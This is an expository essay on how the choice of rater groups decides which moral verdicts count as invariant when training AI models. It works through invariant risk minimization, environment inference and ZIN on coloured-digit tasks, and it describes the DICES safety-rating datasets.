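# Choosing the rater groups across which a moral verdict must hold

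## What it means for a moral verdict to hold across groups of raters

AI developers train and test models using judgments from raters, the crowdworkers, contractors or volunteers who read a description of an act or a chatbot's answer and record what they think of it. A verdict is a judgment that an act, rule or output is right, wrong, harmful or acceptable, for instance that it is bad to help a friend spread fake news. Raters disagree about many verdicts, and some of the disagreement is related to nation, religion, age or politics. One proposal is to train only on verdicts that hold regardless of who the rater is, so that models don't learn the prejudices of any one place or party. This standard is undefined until someone divides the raters into groups, and which verdicts meet it depends on how they are divided.

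### Why train on what does not vary

Developers commonly train chatbots on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The developer uses many such picks to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) sets out the standard formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. The formula has no term for the rater, so whatever the raters have in common goes into the score, including both their good sense and their prejudices.

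Yang put questions from US opinion surveys to seven open reward models and compared the answers they scored highly with the answers real respondents gave. The models matched some groups better than others, and the order was much the same from model to model, though it was very consistent for income groups (a rank correlation of 0.91) and barely consistent for citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. This kind of comparison cannot show whether the match comes from the raters or from the text on which the underlying language models trained.

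Delphi, a model that answers moral questions, is a clearer case. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. It matches such judgments on 92.8% of unseen examples. It also labels eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. The researchers also tested it on about 8,000 statements that people of some identity have some human right. Its answers contradicted 1.3% of them, and the worst results concerned economic status, with poor and homeless people among those most affected. To count those disagreements as errors, Jiang and colleagues had to assume that everyone has all the rights in question. Looking for verdicts that stay the same across raters is appealing partly because it seems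 to need no such assumption.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a model to pick up its raters' errors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) points out that when a human labeller makes a mistake, a model that predicts the human's answer fits the training data better than one that reports the truth. The example is a factual mistake about what a security camera shows, but the argument also applies to ethics if raters can make moral mistakes. A model may even exaggerate the errors it copies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly certain quirks of an answer correlate with the preferences of people and of reward models, and concludes that the models often rely on these quirks more than people do. The quirks are artifacts of the data, not moral opinions, so this is only indirect evidence about moral bias.

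If a bias is local, meaning that one group of raters has it and the others don't, it will show up as a difference between groups, and a training method that ignores whatever differs between groups will ignore the bias too. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the training method of that name, makes the same argument about photographs. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, so a model should drop it, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. The paper also argues from physics that if the same equations cover a falling apple and the planets, gravitation is probably real.

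According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, David Hume conjectured that people make moral judgments by setting aside their own interests and taking up an impartial point of view, and that they agree because all of them can take up this point of view. John Rawls later used consensus to help justify moral principles. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends Rawls against the charge of relying on mere intuition, arguing that Rawls admits only judgments on which competent judges agree. Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's design to an early proposal by Rawls and cite experiments in which philosophical intuitions were surprisingly stable across demographic groups.

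Hume's conjecture supports the training proposal less than it seems to. Hume conjectured that people who share an impartial viewpoint will agree, whereas the proposal infers impartiality from agreement. People can also agree because they share a prejudice, or disagree because one group is right and the rest are wrong. Agreement is better evidence of impartiality when the raters are more unlike each other, just as the apple and the planets make a good pair because they are so different. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten people per scenario which of two actions was preferable, and found that support for actions showing a given trait hardly varied across the demographic groups it recorded. But the participants came mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, so stability across age groups and genders is weak evidence about raters in India. The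 questions also concerned everyday behaviour more than right and wrong.

### The terms and the condition

An axis is an attribute used to divide raters, such as nation, religion, ideology or age. A partition is a division that puts each rater in exactly one group. Dividing by two or more axes produces intersectional groups, such as young Black women. No axis is guaranteed to separate people who think differently. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) warns that raters' demographic attributes are at best an imperfect proxy for diversity of moral views.

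Machine-learning researchers use "environment" for one of the groups of data across which a learned relation must stay the same. For Arjovsky and colleagues, environments can be different places, times or measuring conditions. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) use "environments" and "groups" interchangeably, and note that assigning examples to environments implicitly defines which variation the model should disregard. When the data are moral judgments and the environments are groups of raters, the way raters are grouped determines which differences of opinion count as noise.

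Invariance is sameness across every group of a stated partition. Creager and colleagues write the condition for a model as

E[Y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[Y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

for every value h and every pair of environments e₁ and e₂. Here x is the case under judgment. Y is 1 if the rater approves and 0 if not, so the average E[Y] is just the share of raters who approve. Φ(x) stands for the features of the case that the model uses. In words: take all the cases to which the model assigns the same features, and the share of approving raters must be equal in every group. An invariance constraint brings this condition into training, as a penalty on the model for relying on anything whose link to approval changes from group to group.

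For a single fixed verdict, the case x is constant, so Φ(x) is also constant and drops out of the formula. The condition simplifies to E[Y | e₁] = E[Y | e₂], which means that the same percentage of raters approves in each group. Verdicts that meet this condition under a given partition are retained, and the rest are removed.

A model can meet the general condition even when individual verdicts fail the simple one. Suppose 80% of raters in one nation and 30% in another approve of one act, and the figures are reversed for a second act. If the two acts come up equally often and the model's features do not distinguish them, the average approval rate is 55% in both nations, and the model incurs no penalty. Creager and colleagues mention the extreme case, a model that treats every input alike, and Arjovsky and colleagues remark that "not all invariances are interesting". Both papers therefore require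 the model to predict well in addition to being invariant.

### Four invented verdicts

The following invented example has two nations, each with religious and secular raters, making four cells of equal size. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of each cell that approves of a verdict.

| | Nation 1, religious | Nation 1, secular | Nation 2, religious | Nation 2, secular | Divided by nation | Divided by religion | Divided by both |
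|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict 1 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 20 | retained (55 and 55) | removed (90 and 20) | removed |
| Verdict 2 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 | removed (80 and 30) | retained (55 and 55) | removed |
| Verdict 3 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | retained (50 and 50) | retained (50 and 50) | removed |
| Verdict 4 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | retained | retained | retained |

A developer who divides raters by nation keeps Verdict 1, even though religious and secular raters disagree widely on it, and rejects Verdict 2. A developer who divides them by religion does the reverse. Both have tested for invariance correctly, using the same judgments from the same people.

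Verdict 3 passes by nation and by religion, yet religious raters in nation 1 approve of it four times as often as religious raters in nation 2. Testing each axis separately is therefore no substitute for testing combinations of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes the same pattern in an algorithm's decisions. Its hypothetical classifier accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are evenly and independently distributed, the classifier accepts half of all men, women, black people and white people, so it appears fair on each axis even though it rejects every black woman.

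The equal cell sizes matter a lot in this example. If nation 1 were 80% religious and nation 2 only 20%, with opinions in every cell unchanged, approval of Verdict 1 would be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76% in nation 1 and 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20 = 34% in nation 2. Verdict 1 would then fail by nation as well as by religion, although religious raters in the two nations would still be equally likely to approve. If the two nations supplied equal numbers of raters, Verdict 2 would also fail on both axes, with approval by religion at 70% against 40%. Verdict 3 would still pass both single-axis tests, with 68% approval in each nation and each religious group.

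The verdicts in the example stopped passing because of who was in each group, not because any rater changed their mind. With real data, the effect can even reverse a comparison. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a fictional admissions table adapted from medical figures. Within each of two races, applicants of gender A are admitted at a higher rate than those of gender B (93.1% against 86.7%, and 73.0% against 68.8%). Overall they are admitted at a lower rate (78.0% against 82.6%), because most applicants of gender A belong to the race with the lower admission rate. A developer could reweight the raters so that both nations had the same religious mix, and Verdict 1 would then pass by nation again at 55%. But that treats religious composition as a distortion to correct rather than as part of what makes the two nations different,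 and the approval rates alone don't show which it is.

### Finer and coarser partitions

A refinement of a partition splits its groups further. For example, dividing raters by nation and religion together refines both the division by nation and the division by religion. Any verdict that holds across the finer partition also holds across every coarser one made by merging its groups.

1. If a share p of raters approves in every fine group, and a merged group draws fractions w₁, …, wₖ of its members from k of them, then approval in the merged group is w₁p + … + wₖp = p, since the fractions add up to 1.
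2. This is true of every merged group, so approval is p in all of them and the verdict passes.

A verdict that holds across a set of groups may fail when those groups are split further. Verdict 3, for example, holds across nations but fails when each nation is split by religion. Refining a partition in this way can remove verdicts but never restore one. Neither the division by nation nor the division by religion refines the other, so a verdict can hold under either one and fail under the other.

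Real samples rarely show exact equality, so anyone who applies the test needs a tolerance. Foulds and colleagues measure inequality by ε, the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' rates for the same outcome, which is zero when all groups are equal. They prove that ε for a set of crossed attributes is never smaller than ε for any subset of them, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers averaged. This is the refinement fact in approximate form. In their admissions table, ε is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for the two together. For Verdict 1 with the uneven nations, the largest ratio between nations is in the share of raters who do not approve, 66% against 24%, so ε is about 1.0. Across the four cells, the largest ratio is 80% against 10%, so ε is about 2.1.

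The choice of tolerance also affects small groups. Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. Foulds and colleagues object that this discounts minorities, and use the example of a majority with a rate of 80% and a minority with a rate of 10%. If those are approval rates and the minority makes up 2% of the raters, the weighted gap is about 0.014, which passes a tolerance of 0.02 even though 90% of the minority withhold approval. ε ignores group size, so it is about 2.1 however small the minority is. In defence of the weighting, a handful of raters gives a poor estimate of what their group thinks, so a test that ignores group size will sometimes discard a verdict because of sampling noise.

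The refinement fact has two limiting cases. With a single group that contains everyone, every verdict passes because there is nothing to compare. With one rater per group, approval in each group is either 0% or 100%, so only unanimous verdicts pass, and Verdict 4 would fail despite its 95% approval in every cell.

Adding axes quickly moves a partition towards the second limit. Ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,024 cells, more than the number of raters in a pool of 1,000. Kearns and colleagues point out that any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of exactly the people it gets wrong, so nobody can insist on equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup. Similarly, if a verdict is not unanimous, raters can be split into just two groups, those who approve and those who don't, with approval at 100% in one and 0% in the other. Requiring a verdict to hold for every possible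 group is therefore the same as requiring unanimity.

### Invariance without agreement

A verdict is invariant when approval is equal across groups, even if that approval is low. If 55% of raters in every group approve a verdict, it passes the test perfectly, although the other 45% reject it or at least do not endorse it. This happens with Verdict 1 in the table when raters are divided by nation with equal cells. The 55% in each nation is the average of religious raters, who mostly approve, and secular raters, who mostly don't, so a developer who keeps the verdict keeps an unresolved religious dispute in the training data.

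The way a developer turns judgments into labels can then hide the dispute. *A Word on Machine Ethics* describes a procedure from the Delphi work in which three crowdworkers assessed each of the model's answers and the majority vote became the correct label. If 55% of people approve of a verdict, a random trio will produce an approving majority about 57% of the time. Because the label records only yes or no, a yes for this verdict looks the same as a yes for one that 95% of people approve.

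Agreement can also occur without invariance. Suppose that 95% of one group and 75% of another approve of something. A majority vote within either group would give the same label, but a training rule that strictly required equal approval would discard the verdict. A developer who cares about agreement could instead require, for example, at least 70% approval in every group. That rule would keep this verdict and Verdict 4, and remove the one at 55% however evenly its support is spread.

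## The coloured-digit experiments, where two partitions of the same data give opposite results

The effect of the partition on invariance is easiest to study in purpose-built data, because the builder knows the right answer. Machine-learning researchers did this between 2019 and 2022 with pictures of handwritten digits, because they wanted models that keep working when conditions change. Their work did not involve moral judgments, but it produced the training method that the moral proposal borrows and a proof that the partition cannot be inferred from pooled data.

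### Invariant risk minimization

Ordinary training pools all the examples and looks for the model with the lowest average error. Arjovsky and colleagues object that pooling destroys information. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a popular dataset, came from different writers, and its creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. After the shuffle, nobody can tell which patterns held for every writer and which for only some.

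Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, keeps the environments apart. A representation Φ turns a picture into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, where the loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. The training problem is to choose Φ and w so as to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment e.

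Unlike ordinary training, this requires w to be a single classifier that could not be improved by refitting it to any one environment. For the usual loss functions, this requirement is equivalent to the invariance equation in the previous section, which requires cases with the same features to have the same average label in every environment.

To test this, Arjovsky and colleagues adapted MNIST. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each picture red or green, so that colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment, 90% in another, and 10% in the test environment.

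A classifier that uses only colour should be 80% confident in one training environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. Using both shape and colour doesn't solve this. When shape indicates label 1 and colour indicates label 0, the chance that the label is 1 is 43% in one environment and 25% in the other. With shape alone, the right confidence is 75% in every environment, so the same classifier is best in all of them.

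Solving the problem exactly is hard, because checking the requirement on w means solving a smaller training problem for each environment inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the requirement with a penalty. They let Φ(x) be the prediction itself and imagine multiplying every prediction by a number w. The rule becomes

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

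If the slope is zero in an environment, making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not help there. A model that reads colour with the confidence that suits the pooled data, 85%, is overconfident where colour matches 80% of labels and underconfident where it matches 90%. Both slopes are non-zero, and squaring stops them from cancelling. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and with λ at zero the rule is ordinary training.

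Ordinary training scored 87.4% in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment, because the model had learned to rely on colour and the test reversed the link between colour and label. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A model trained on greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test, and a model that uses only shape can't be expected to beat 75%.

This result required two environments in which colour was reliable to different degrees. Two random halves of the data would not have worked, because every feature would be equally reliable in both. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that splitting data on an arbitrary variable can produce environments that differ a lot but "destroy the invariance of interest". Their theory simply assumes that the environments are diverse and that the desired invariance holds in all of them.

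### Two ways to divide 10,000 rows

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) argue in *ZIN* that a learner can't find the stable features from pooled examples without either a partition or further assumptions. They give a small example to show why.

The example has a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no features. In the pooled data, feature 1 matches the label 75% of the time and feature 2 matches it 85% of the time. Two different processes could have produced these data.

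- In the process where feature 1 is stable, the label copies feature 1 with probability 75%. Feature 2 then copies the label, with probability 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. This is the original digit task, with shape as feature 1 and colour as feature 2.
- In the process where feature 2 is stable, the label copies feature 2 with probability 85%. Feature 1 then copies the label, with probability 80% in one environment and 70% in the other.

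The environments are the same size, so the varying feature averages 85% under one process and 75% under the other, and the pooled data are identical.

Lin and colleagues present these as two alternative histories, but they can also be two columns in a single spreadsheet. Filling in each column requires calculating the probability, under that column's process, that each row came from the first of the process's two environments. If feature 1 is stable, a row belongs to group 1 with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) = 8/17 when feature 2 matches the label, and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3 otherwise. If feature 2 is stable, a row belongs to group A with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 8/15 when feature 1 matches the label, and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 2/5 otherwise. With 10,000 rows, the expected counts are all whole numbers.

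| | All rows | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features match the label | 6,375 | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 |
| Only feature 1 matches | 1,125 | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 |
| Only feature 2 matches | 2,125 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 |
| Neither matches | 375 | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Feature 1 matches in | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
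| Feature 2 matches in | 85% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

Given the same rows, features and labels, someone who requires invariance across groups 1 and 2 will keep feature 1 and drop feature 2, while someone who requires it across groups A and B will do the opposite.

Using both columns at once doesn't resolve the conflict. If the two assignments are independent for each row, crossing them gives four groups of 2,500, each with a different combination of match rates: 80% or 70% for feature 1, and 80% or 90% for feature 2. A finer partition can only rule features out, so both features now fail, and the only prediction that passes in all four groups is 50% for every row.

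The rows alone can't show which column records where each row came from and which is an artefact, because they look the same in both cases. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the columns came about. If the data arose from the process in which feature 1 is stable, the column with groups 1 and 2 is the record and the other is the artefact, and if they arose from the other process, the reverse is true. One might object that both columns are rigged, since filling them in meant looking at the labels and nobody assigns a nationality that way, but under either process one of them still matches where the rows came from.

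Lin and colleagues generalise the example in their Theorem 1. Take pooled data from several environments, with some stable features and some spurious ones. There is always another process that produces exactly the same pooled data and in which at least one of the spurious features is stable. The proof is short when there is one stable feature. The joint distribution of everything in the data is equal to

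P(spurious) · P(label | spurious) · P(stable | label, spurious).

Read from left to right, this describes a way to generate the data: first draw the spurious feature, then generate the label from it, then generate the other feature from both. The data have the same distribution as before, but the label now depends directly on the feature that used to be spurious.

The theorem concerns data that consist only of inputs and labels. It does not rule out finding the stable features with the help of a partition, other information about each row, or an assumption about how spurious features behave. Nor does it imply that the two processes are equally plausible, and someone who knows the dataset's history might well know that one of them is absurd. The proof shows only that the new process reproduces the pooled data. It does not construct environments for that process, so it doesn't guarantee that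 anyone could record a column such as groups A and B. The worked example supplies such a column, but only for that example.

To test this on real networks, Lin and colleagues made a second version of the coloured digits in which colour determines the label, with 15% noise, and the reliability of shape varies. In its test environment, shape matches the label only 10% of the time. Their accuracies on the test sets, in percent, were as follows.

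| Training method | Uses the partition | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the stable feature only | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Learning from failure | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |

IRM does well on both tasks when the researchers label each picture with its environment. Ordinary training does well only when the stable feature is the stronger one, as does learning from failure, a method that gives extra weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong. EIIL, which infers its own partition, matches IRM on one task and does far worse than chance on the other.

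### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Creager and colleagues introduced environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), a method for data without environment labels. It starts with a reference model, usually one trained in the ordinary way. The algorithm keeps that model fixed and gives each training example a probability of belonging to one of two environments, then adjusts these probabilities to maximise the reference model's IRM penalty. This produces the groups across which the reference model is least invariant. The algorithm then discards the reference model and trains a new one to be invariant across those groups.

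Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies entirely on one spurious feature, the groups that violate invariance most are the examples where that feature agrees with the label and the examples where it disagrees. In the 10,000 rows, if the reference model relies on feature 2, one group has the 8,500 rows where feature 2 matches the label and the other has the 1,500 where it doesn't. Feature 2 is therefore always right in the first group and never in the second. Feature 1 is right 75% of the time in both groups (6,375 of the 8,500 rows and 1,125 of the 1,500), so the new model will keep feature 1.

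If the reference model relies on feature 1 instead, the groups have 7,500 and 2,500 rows. Feature 2 is right in 85% of each group (6,375 and 2,125 rows), so the new model will keep feature 2. In this example, EIIL removes whichever feature the reference model used.

That explains the 17.8%. The two digit tasks have the same pooled data apart from sampling noise, so ordinary training produces much the same reference model for both. That model relies on colour because colour is the stronger signal, and EIIL then removes colour in both tasks. Its training accuracy was about the same in each, 72.5% and 74.0%, close to the 75% that shape alone would give. The tests differed, because one version kept shape reliable and the other reversed it.

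EIIL therefore depends on ordinary training learning the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the share of flipped labels in the original task. When more than 20% are flipped, colour is the better predictor, so the reference model learns colour and EIIL does as well as IRM or better. When less than 10% are flipped, shape is the better predictor, so the reference model learns shape and EIIL fails. EIIL worked at every noise level when they used a reference model hand-written to read only colour, but someone who can write that model already knows that colour is spurious.

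When the assumption holds, the groups the algorithm finds can be better than the ones people supply. In Creager and colleagues' own run of the standard task, EIIL scored 68.4% on the test and IRM with the original environments scored 65.5%. The original environments differ only in whether colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time, and a split between examples where it always matches and examples where it never does gives a much sharper contrast.

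They also used EIIL to predict the toxicity of a large set of online comments, a task closer to moral judgment than recognising digits. Models tend to do badly on comments associated with certain identity groups. EIIL split the comments into one environment containing the reference model's errors and another containing its correct answers, and accuracy for the worst-off identity group rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. A method that had the group labels during training reached 69.8%. EIIL didn't see those labels in training, but the researchers tuned every method's settings by its accuracy on the worst-off group in a validation set, so someone still had to list the groups that mattered, at a later and less visible stage.

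Using EIIL on moral judgments would mean assuming that the strongest pattern in the pooled verdicts is a prejudice, which may sometimes be true. But if raters mostly disapprove of acts that hurt someone, an ordinary reference model will rely on harm, and EIIL will search for groups that make harm seem an unreliable guide.

### What side information can do

Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which each example comes with extra information Z, such as the time or place of recording, and the algorithm may use only Z to form groups. Their method, ZIN, searches for the division by Z that makes the invariance penalty largest, while the model is trained to keep both its loss and that penalty small. Whether ZIN finds the stable features depends on two conditions. Here H denotes the uncertainty that remains about the label Y once other quantities are known, X_v the stable features, and ρ(Z)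 a division into groups that uses only Z.

1. Knowing the group adds nothing to the stable features: H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every possible division ρ(Z).
2. For each spurious feature X_s there is at least one division that exposes it, meaning that H(Y | X_s) exceeds H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) by some fixed positive amount.

If both conditions hold, along with some technical assumptions, the method recovers exactly the stable features. If condition 1 fails, it drops some stable features, and if condition 2 fails, it keeps some spurious ones. EIIL breaks condition 1 because it can assign each example to a group individually, using its label. An algorithm that can do this can find groups in which any imperfect predictor looks unstable.

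In the spreadsheet, a Z that records groups 1 and 2 satisfies the conditions if feature 1 is the stable one, and a Z that records groups A and B satisfies them if feature 2 is. A Z that records both columns breaks condition 1 either way. The conditions refer to the stable features, which the researcher is trying to find, so pooled data alone cannot show whether a given Z is suitable. Lin and colleagues accept this and say that choosing Z requires some prior knowledge of how it is connected to the label. In particular, Z must not be a direct cause or a direct effect of the label.

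ZIN works well when it has a good Z. In one simulation, the reliability of a spurious feature changed halfway through a period. Using only the time of each example as Z, ZIN averaged 87.5% accuracy over four test environments. IRM with the true partition averaged 87.6%, ordinary training 75.4% and EIIL 38.4%.

The choice of Z made a large difference on real data. The task was to predict whether people in celebrity photographs were smiling, and the researchers had arranged for smiling to correlate with gender. They withheld gender from ZIN and gave it other annotations, such as whether the person looks young or wears glasses. With one annotation, accuracy on the worst test set was 47.6%, no better than ordinary training. Accuracy rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender as the partition.

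More information can also make results worse. When the task was to classify land from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing, ZIN scored 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate as Z. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to climate containing information about the type of land, which breaks condition 1. EIIL scored 64.8%, so ZIN beat it only when Z was location.

Even a suitable Z can be divided in different ways. In a set of house sales, Z was the year of construction, and no true partition existed. For IRM, the researchers divided the years 1900 to 1950 into five equal segments, as most people would. ZIN learned its own division of the same years. On houses built later, the average squared error was 0.446 for IRM and 0.334 for ZIN.

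### Failures when the groups are right

Even a correct partition may fail if it has too few environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have one that changes with the environment. When the data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of changing features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses the changing features satisfies the IRM requirement in every training environment and has lower error there than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it.

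The reason is that changing features can be combined. Each may vary across three nations, for example, while some weighted sum of them happens to relate to the label in the same way in all three. Every additional environment makes such a coincidence less likely. A pool of raters usually includes only a modest number of nations or religions, and descriptions of acts can differ in a great many ways, so moral data probably have too few environments to meet this threshold. The exact threshold applies to Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model, though, and is not a count of how many nations a developer needs.

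The result is worse for non-linear data. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that agrees with the ideal one on almost all the training data and incurs only a tiny penalty. In an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and if the changing features reverse their relation to the label, it is wrong almost every time. This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that a given training run will find it.

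The penalty itself can also be at fault. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the digit task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. With the original numbers, the practical version of IRM finds the right answer. They then let shape match the label 90% of the time and colour 80% and 75% in the two training environments. With these numbers, the linear form of IRM that the penalty approximates relied on colour more than ordinary training did. In a test environment where colour matched the label only 10% of the time, its squared-error loss was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the ideal invariant predictor.

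The penalty checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would help. A predictor can pass that check without satisfying the full invariance condition, and in this example one that uses colour does. Adding more training environments in which colour matches more than 72% of the time does not change this. But all three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers here and differ only in how confident they are. When Kamath and colleagues trained actual networks on digit pictures with these numbers, IRM did about as badly as ordinary training.

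Kamath and colleagues also noticed that the original experiment had tuned only IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues had tried many random settings for it and kept the network with the highest worst-case accuracy across all the environments, including the test environment, but had picked the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues used random settings for both methods, IRM still beat ordinary training on the original task. But when they chose among the IRM networks by training objective alone, the chosen network had a higher test loss than a model that ignores the picture. Getting the good results required choosing settings with data from an environment in which colour had flipped, and whoever supplied that data had to know to flip colour.

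Another difficulty, which Kamath and colleagues point out, is that random noise in finite samples makes every correlation differ slightly between environments, so a strict requirement will probably leave no useful predictor. When they changed the matching rates of three environments by at most half a percentage point, the strict form of linear IRM went from the right answer to predicting nothing. Moderate values of λ avoid this, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ.

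In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, which does not depend on the penalty or the sample, two features are each related to the label in the same way in every environment, but no rule that combines them is invariant. Both features pass the full test, and IRM selects the one with the lower loss in the training environments, even though it may do worse than the other elsewhere. They conclude that the right notion of invariance "depends on what we know about the set of all environments".

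### From digits to moral verdicts

The spreadsheet could easily represent moral judgments. Suppose feature 1 is whether an act hurt someone, feature 2 is whether it broke a local custom, and the label is whether the rater disapproved. Suppose also that each rater judges incidents from their own town, groups 1 and 2 are nations, and groups A and B are religions. A developer who requires invariance across nations gets a model that predicts disapproval from harm alone, while one who requires it across religions gets a model that predicts disapproval from breaches of custom alone. The numbers are invented, but they show that such a pool of judgments is possible, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either model.

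Theorem 1 applies less directly because it concerns data with no partition, whereas a developer who collects moral judgments can ask the raters for their nation, religion, age and politics. The developer has too many candidate partitions, each of which accurately records something about the raters. Lin and colleagues' conditions for side information would help the developer choose among them if anyone knew which features of an act should affect the verdict.

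Rater groups also do not match the environments in the theory. Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments to differ in many ways, but the average label given its direct causes must be the same in all of them. A speaker in the dialogue at the end of their paper argues that predicting human annotations is a stable problem if the annotation process is "close to deterministic and shared across environments". People who label cows roughly share such a process, but people who judge whether an act is wrong may not. If they don't, the average label given its direct causes differs between groups, which violates the theory's requirement.

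The same mismatch affects side information. If raters of all religions judge the same randomly chosen cases, religion is unrelated to the cases, so it can be related to the verdicts only by influencing the raters' judgment or through something else about the raters that correlates with religion. If religion does influence judgment, it is a direct cause of the label, and Lin and colleagues exclude direct causes from Z. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply in the only situation where dividing raters by religion would remove anything.

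A defender of the proposal could answer that it aims only to keep what the groups have in common, not to discover what causes each rater's verdict, so it needs no causal theory. That seems right, but it gives up the reason for trusting a stable feature in the digit task. There, stability suggested that the feature caused the label, and a feature that causes the label should go on predicting it in new conditions. If a verdict is kept because several groups happen to share it, we need some other reason to trust it.

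The largest difference from moral verdicts is that researchers designed the digits and chose which feature should count. Arjovsky and colleagues treated shape as real and colour as spurious, and built a test set in which colour misleads, while Lin and colleagues did the reverse. EIIL did the same thing in both experiments, but because of those choices its 67.2% counts as a success and its 17.8% as a failure. A developer with one model that condemns harm and another that condemns breaches of custom has no such test set, and would have to decide which verdicts are correct in order to build one.

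Arjovsky and colleagues briefly suggest applying their method to groups of people. A predictor would then be invariant if "the best way to treat individuals with similar relevant features" were the same in every group. In the digit task, whoever coloured the pictures knows that colour is not a relevant feature, but raters who disagree about whether it matters which hand a person eats with are disagreeing about which features are relevant.

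## Safety ratings divided by race, age and gender

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published datasets of safety ratings built to compare demographic groups. The raters judged whether a chatbot's reply was unsafe or an image was harmful, and reported their own race, age and gender. Anyone can therefore divide the same ratings by any of these traits and see which verdicts hold across the groups.

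In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) deliberately preserve differences between raters rather than treat them as bias, because they expect those differences to matter when people use the models. None of the studies trained a model under an invariance constraint, so any claim about which verdicts a given division of raters would retain or remove is an inference from the published ratings.

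### A pool in which everyone rated everything

DICES-350 contains 350 conversations in which testers tried to provoke a chatbot into giving undesirable answers. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States to rate every conversation, then dropped 19 of them for careless work. This left 104 ratings per conversation, while most annotation projects collect three to five. For each conversation, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and the rest were unsure.

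The plan was to recruit equal numbers of raters from 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups (Generation Z, Millennials, and Generation X or older) and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Latino and white). The final pool was less even and included 13 multiracial raters. It had 57 women and 47 men, but the 12 groups were not divided by gender.

Google's in-house safety experts also labelled every conversation. Their label differed from the raters' majority in 34% of cases, and in nearly all of those the experts called the conversation unsafe while most raters called it safe. The experts' labels can't serve as an answer key like the one in the digit experiments, because it is debatable whether experts or the public should decide what is unsafe.

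Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe one conversation in which a tester proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully encouraged it. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe. The share depended on how one grouped them:

| Division | Share who chose "unsafe" | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | women 61%, men 55% | 6 points |
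| Age | Generation X or older 67%, Generation Z 55% | 12 points |
| Race | Black raters 70%, white raters 36% | 34 points |

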